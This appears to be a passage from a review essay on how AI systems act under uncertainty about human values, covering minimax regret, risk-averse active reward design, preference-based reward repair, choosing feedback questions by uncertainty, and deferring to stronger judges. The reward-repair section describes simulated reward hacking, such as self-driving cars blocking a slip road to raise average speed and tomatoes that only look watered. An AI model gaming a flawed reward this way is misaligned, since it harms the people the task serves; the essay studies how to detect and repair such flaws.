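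A system that uses minimax regret can reverse its plan without learning anything new. Suppose V3 scores B at −5 instead of −4, and A is available only today. The largest regrets are 21 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C, so the system skips A and plans to do B tomorrow. Once A is gone, B's largest regret is still 6 but C's has fallen to 5, so the system does C instead.

Halpern and Leung (2015) proved in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* that such reversals disappear if the system learns nothing between decisions and keeps measuring regret against the options it has given up. If it does learn something, keeping those options in the comparison is necessary to prevent reversals but not sufficient. They cite Epstein and Le Breton's 1993 result that, under minimal assumptions, only a maximiser of expected utility is sure to avoid reversals when information arrives.

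Worst-case systems can also be consistent if their beliefs meet a condition called rectangularity, which Halpern and Leung say often fails in practice. Rectangularity roughly means that an adversary may choose a new hypothesis after each observation. In Taylor's case, the adversary could then make the signal wrong every time, so the system would be consistent only because it never planned to use the signal.

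### Caution until the answers arrive

These problems matter less if designers decide when the system asks and use the cautious rule only for acting in the meantime. Liampas (2023) took this approach in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, which builds on Active Inverse Reward Design, a 2019 method by Mindermann and colleagues. The earlier method shows a person a few candidate reward functions and asks which leads to the best behaviour in a training environment. It uses the answer to update a posterior over reward functions, and it picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

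Liampas asked the person the same question in several environments, because a single environment may not contain the situations that distinguish two reward functions. Between rounds of questions, a cautious planner controlled the robot. It scored each cell of a 12-by-12 grid by the lowest of 10 or 100 rewards sampled from the posterior, or with a variance penalty.

The original method came close to the best possible behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. With several environments, the new method identified it after one to six questions, but the person had to answer each question separately for every environment, so the fairer figure is 10 to 30 answers. When Liampas added unfamiliar features in each round, the method needed about 40 answers. While the robot was still very uncertain, the variance in reward was almost half as large with the cautious planner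 as with one that maximised the average.

The cautious robot tended to stay near its starting point and received much less reward than the averaging robot, a problem that Liampas calls "blindness to success". This gap closed abruptly at about the time the averaging robot's behaviour also became optimal. Caution therefore reduced variance without raising average reward, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the avoided outcomes would have been. The experiment also used a simulated person who knew the true reward function, which no real person could write down.

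### Comparing optimised behaviour with accepted behaviour

Another way to combine caution with questions is to start from a reward function that a person has written and correct it where it gives too much credit. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair. It repeats three steps:

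1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Ask people to compare what this policy does with what a reference policy does.
3. Learn a correction, g, to add to the written reward function, then return to the first step.

Suppose the written function gives the new policy's behaviour a 10 and the reference behaviour a 4, but people prefer the reference. The correction could raise the 4 or lower the 10. The training loss penalizes changes to the score of the behaviour people preferred, so training mostly lowers the 10. It also penalizes any change where the written function already matched people's preferences. Both penalties fade over time in case the written function is wrong in other ways. The caution comes from assuming that a disputed score is too high, not from a rule for combining value models.

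Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulations with flawed reward functions. The pandemic policy function left out the political damage from lockdowns, and the insulin treatment function weighted saving money above the patient's health. The function for self-driving cars rewarded average speed, which the cars raised by blocking a slip road so that no others could join the motorway. The fourth function rewarded tomatoes that only looked watered.

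After two corrections, the repaired rewards led to much better behaviour than any rival method in three of the four simulations. In the fourth, traffic, one rival did equally well. By the end, the method matched or beat every rival in all four, and its policies always outperformed the reference policy. Each method was run only three times, with simulated preferences. Asking the questions also required running policies that exploited the flawed reward, which is harmless in a simulator but could harm people in real traffic or medical care.

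One experiment isolated the effect of the choice of questions by giving the new training loss to a rival method, which asked about the pairs of behaviours whose ranking it was least sure of. The rival still learned less than the new method from the same number of comparisons in every simulation except traffic. Shared errors may be part of the reason. Disagreement between value models won't prompt a question about behaviour they all overrate, whereas a system that always shows people what it is about to do would still ask about it.

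### Choosing questions by uncertainty

Reducing uncertainty is a poor goal if the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. In the running example, learning whether V1 is correct removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty, while learning whether V3 is correct removes only 0.47. Yet the V3 question is worth the full 2.1 to an averaging system, three times as much as the V1 question, because A is best under both of the other models. Regan and Boutilier use this kind of difference when they choose questions based on regret.

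Designers also need to decide whether uncertainty should count against a response or in its favour. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how many methods that gather feedback during training add an exploration bonus, so that the language model tries responses that might turn out to be good. A caution penalty does the opposite. A system can use both if it can show a response to a labeller without giving it to a user, applying the bonus when it chooses responses to label and the penalty when it chooses responses for users.

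The best evidence for asking about uncertain cases comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model using a reward model with several final layers. They measured uncertainty by how much the layers' outputs differed, and used it to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the language model performed as well as one trained by a conventional method with 200,000. A larger reward model simulated the human choices. Part of the gain came from updating both models after every 64 comparisons, and from a small change to the training signal that stopped performance from collapsing.

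*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting which pairs of responses to compare. Its method chose prompts on which the language model's responses varied most, then pairs with a large gap in estimated reward. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters, this had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Selection did prevent some failures. When a 2-billion-parameter model learned from random pairs to be harmless, some runs collapsed, which lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 10 to 12 points. With selected pairs, its accuracy hardly changed.

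The two results may differ because a model's responses can vary even when there is little uncertainty about what people want. For example, a model can phrase a greeting in many ways that people like equally. But Gleave and Irving's ensembles did measure uncertainty about preferences, and using them to choose questions still worked no better than choosing at random.

How well a method for choosing questions works also depends on when it is used and how much the compared responses differ. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), asking about the most uncertain comparisons worked poorly at first and caught up later, perhaps because a model trained on little data also estimates its own uncertainty poorly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that some established methods did worse than random selection because they paired responses that were both good, leaving too little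 difference to learn from.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

People can't answer questions fast enough to guide every step of training, but a stronger AI model can answer some of them. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6,766 human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The model compares the two responses directly, so it avoids the arbitrary constants that can make separate reward models appear to disagree. If a pair is too unlike the training data, the system sends it to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict. The system doesn't send pairs merely because the responses are closely matched, since a judge can do little to settle those.

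The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test in which attractive style often conflicts with correct content.

| Share of pairs sent | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Choosing which pairs to send to the judge by uncertainty clearly beat choosing at random, though longer computation offset part of the advantage because the judge took more time over uncertain pairs. On the hardest RM-Bench pairs, accuracy was 65.3% when 44% of all pairs were sent and 78.9% when the judge decided every pair, so the smaller model must have been wrong about many pairs for which its estimated uncertainty was low.

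The effect on trained language models was small. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge and 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs. It was 28.5% when the judge decided a similar share chosen at random, but 26.5% when it decided a random 6%, so differences of this size may be due to chance. A stronger judge may also share the smaller model's mistakes. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people, whose answers could then improve the smaller model.

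All such methods depend on knowing when to ask. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary training treats a preference held with 51% confidence the same as one held with 99%, which makes the resulting uncertainty estimates less reliable. They suggest recording how confident the judge was.

### Wrong answers and decisions that cannot wait

The value of asking falls quickly as mistaken answers become more common. The table shows how much value a system would give up to ask whether V3 is correct, if it doesn't randomise and knows how often the answer is right.

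| Answers that are right | Averaging | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Asking several people helps if their mistakes are independent, but not if none of them notices the harm that V3 describes.

An answer may also arrive too late, and then it matters whether people can undo the action. Suppose the scores in the running example build up evenly over ten days, and a reliable answer arrives after the first day. If the system can stop A at any time, a system that averages starts with A and switches if necessary, for an expected total of 0.64 + 0.9 × 8.5 = 8.29. If A can't be stopped, starting it gives an expected total of 6.4, while doing B for a day and then choosing gives 8.18. The system therefore delays the irreversible action without a special rule for caution, as long as it takes the coming answer into account.

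For reversible choices, this favours averaging, or even some optimism, because mistakes are brief and can be informative. For irreversible ones, it favours a temporary hedge while waiting for people to answer. Starting with C for a day would still give a total of 7.84, so even worst-case caution loses little if it is brief. Liampas argues for this kind of temporary caution. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to a mentor partly because a single wrong move may be irreversible. Brown and colleagues base the degree of caution on the harm a mistake would do, whether or not people could undo it.

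A system that can't get an answer in time still needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. In Brown and colleagues' example, a self-driving car has to act before anyone can tell it what the object in the road is, though slowing down may give it time to find out. In other cases, waiting can have irreversible effects. A system that controls a diabetic patient's insulin can't safely do nothing while it waits for a reply, so its cautious option has to be an established treatment.
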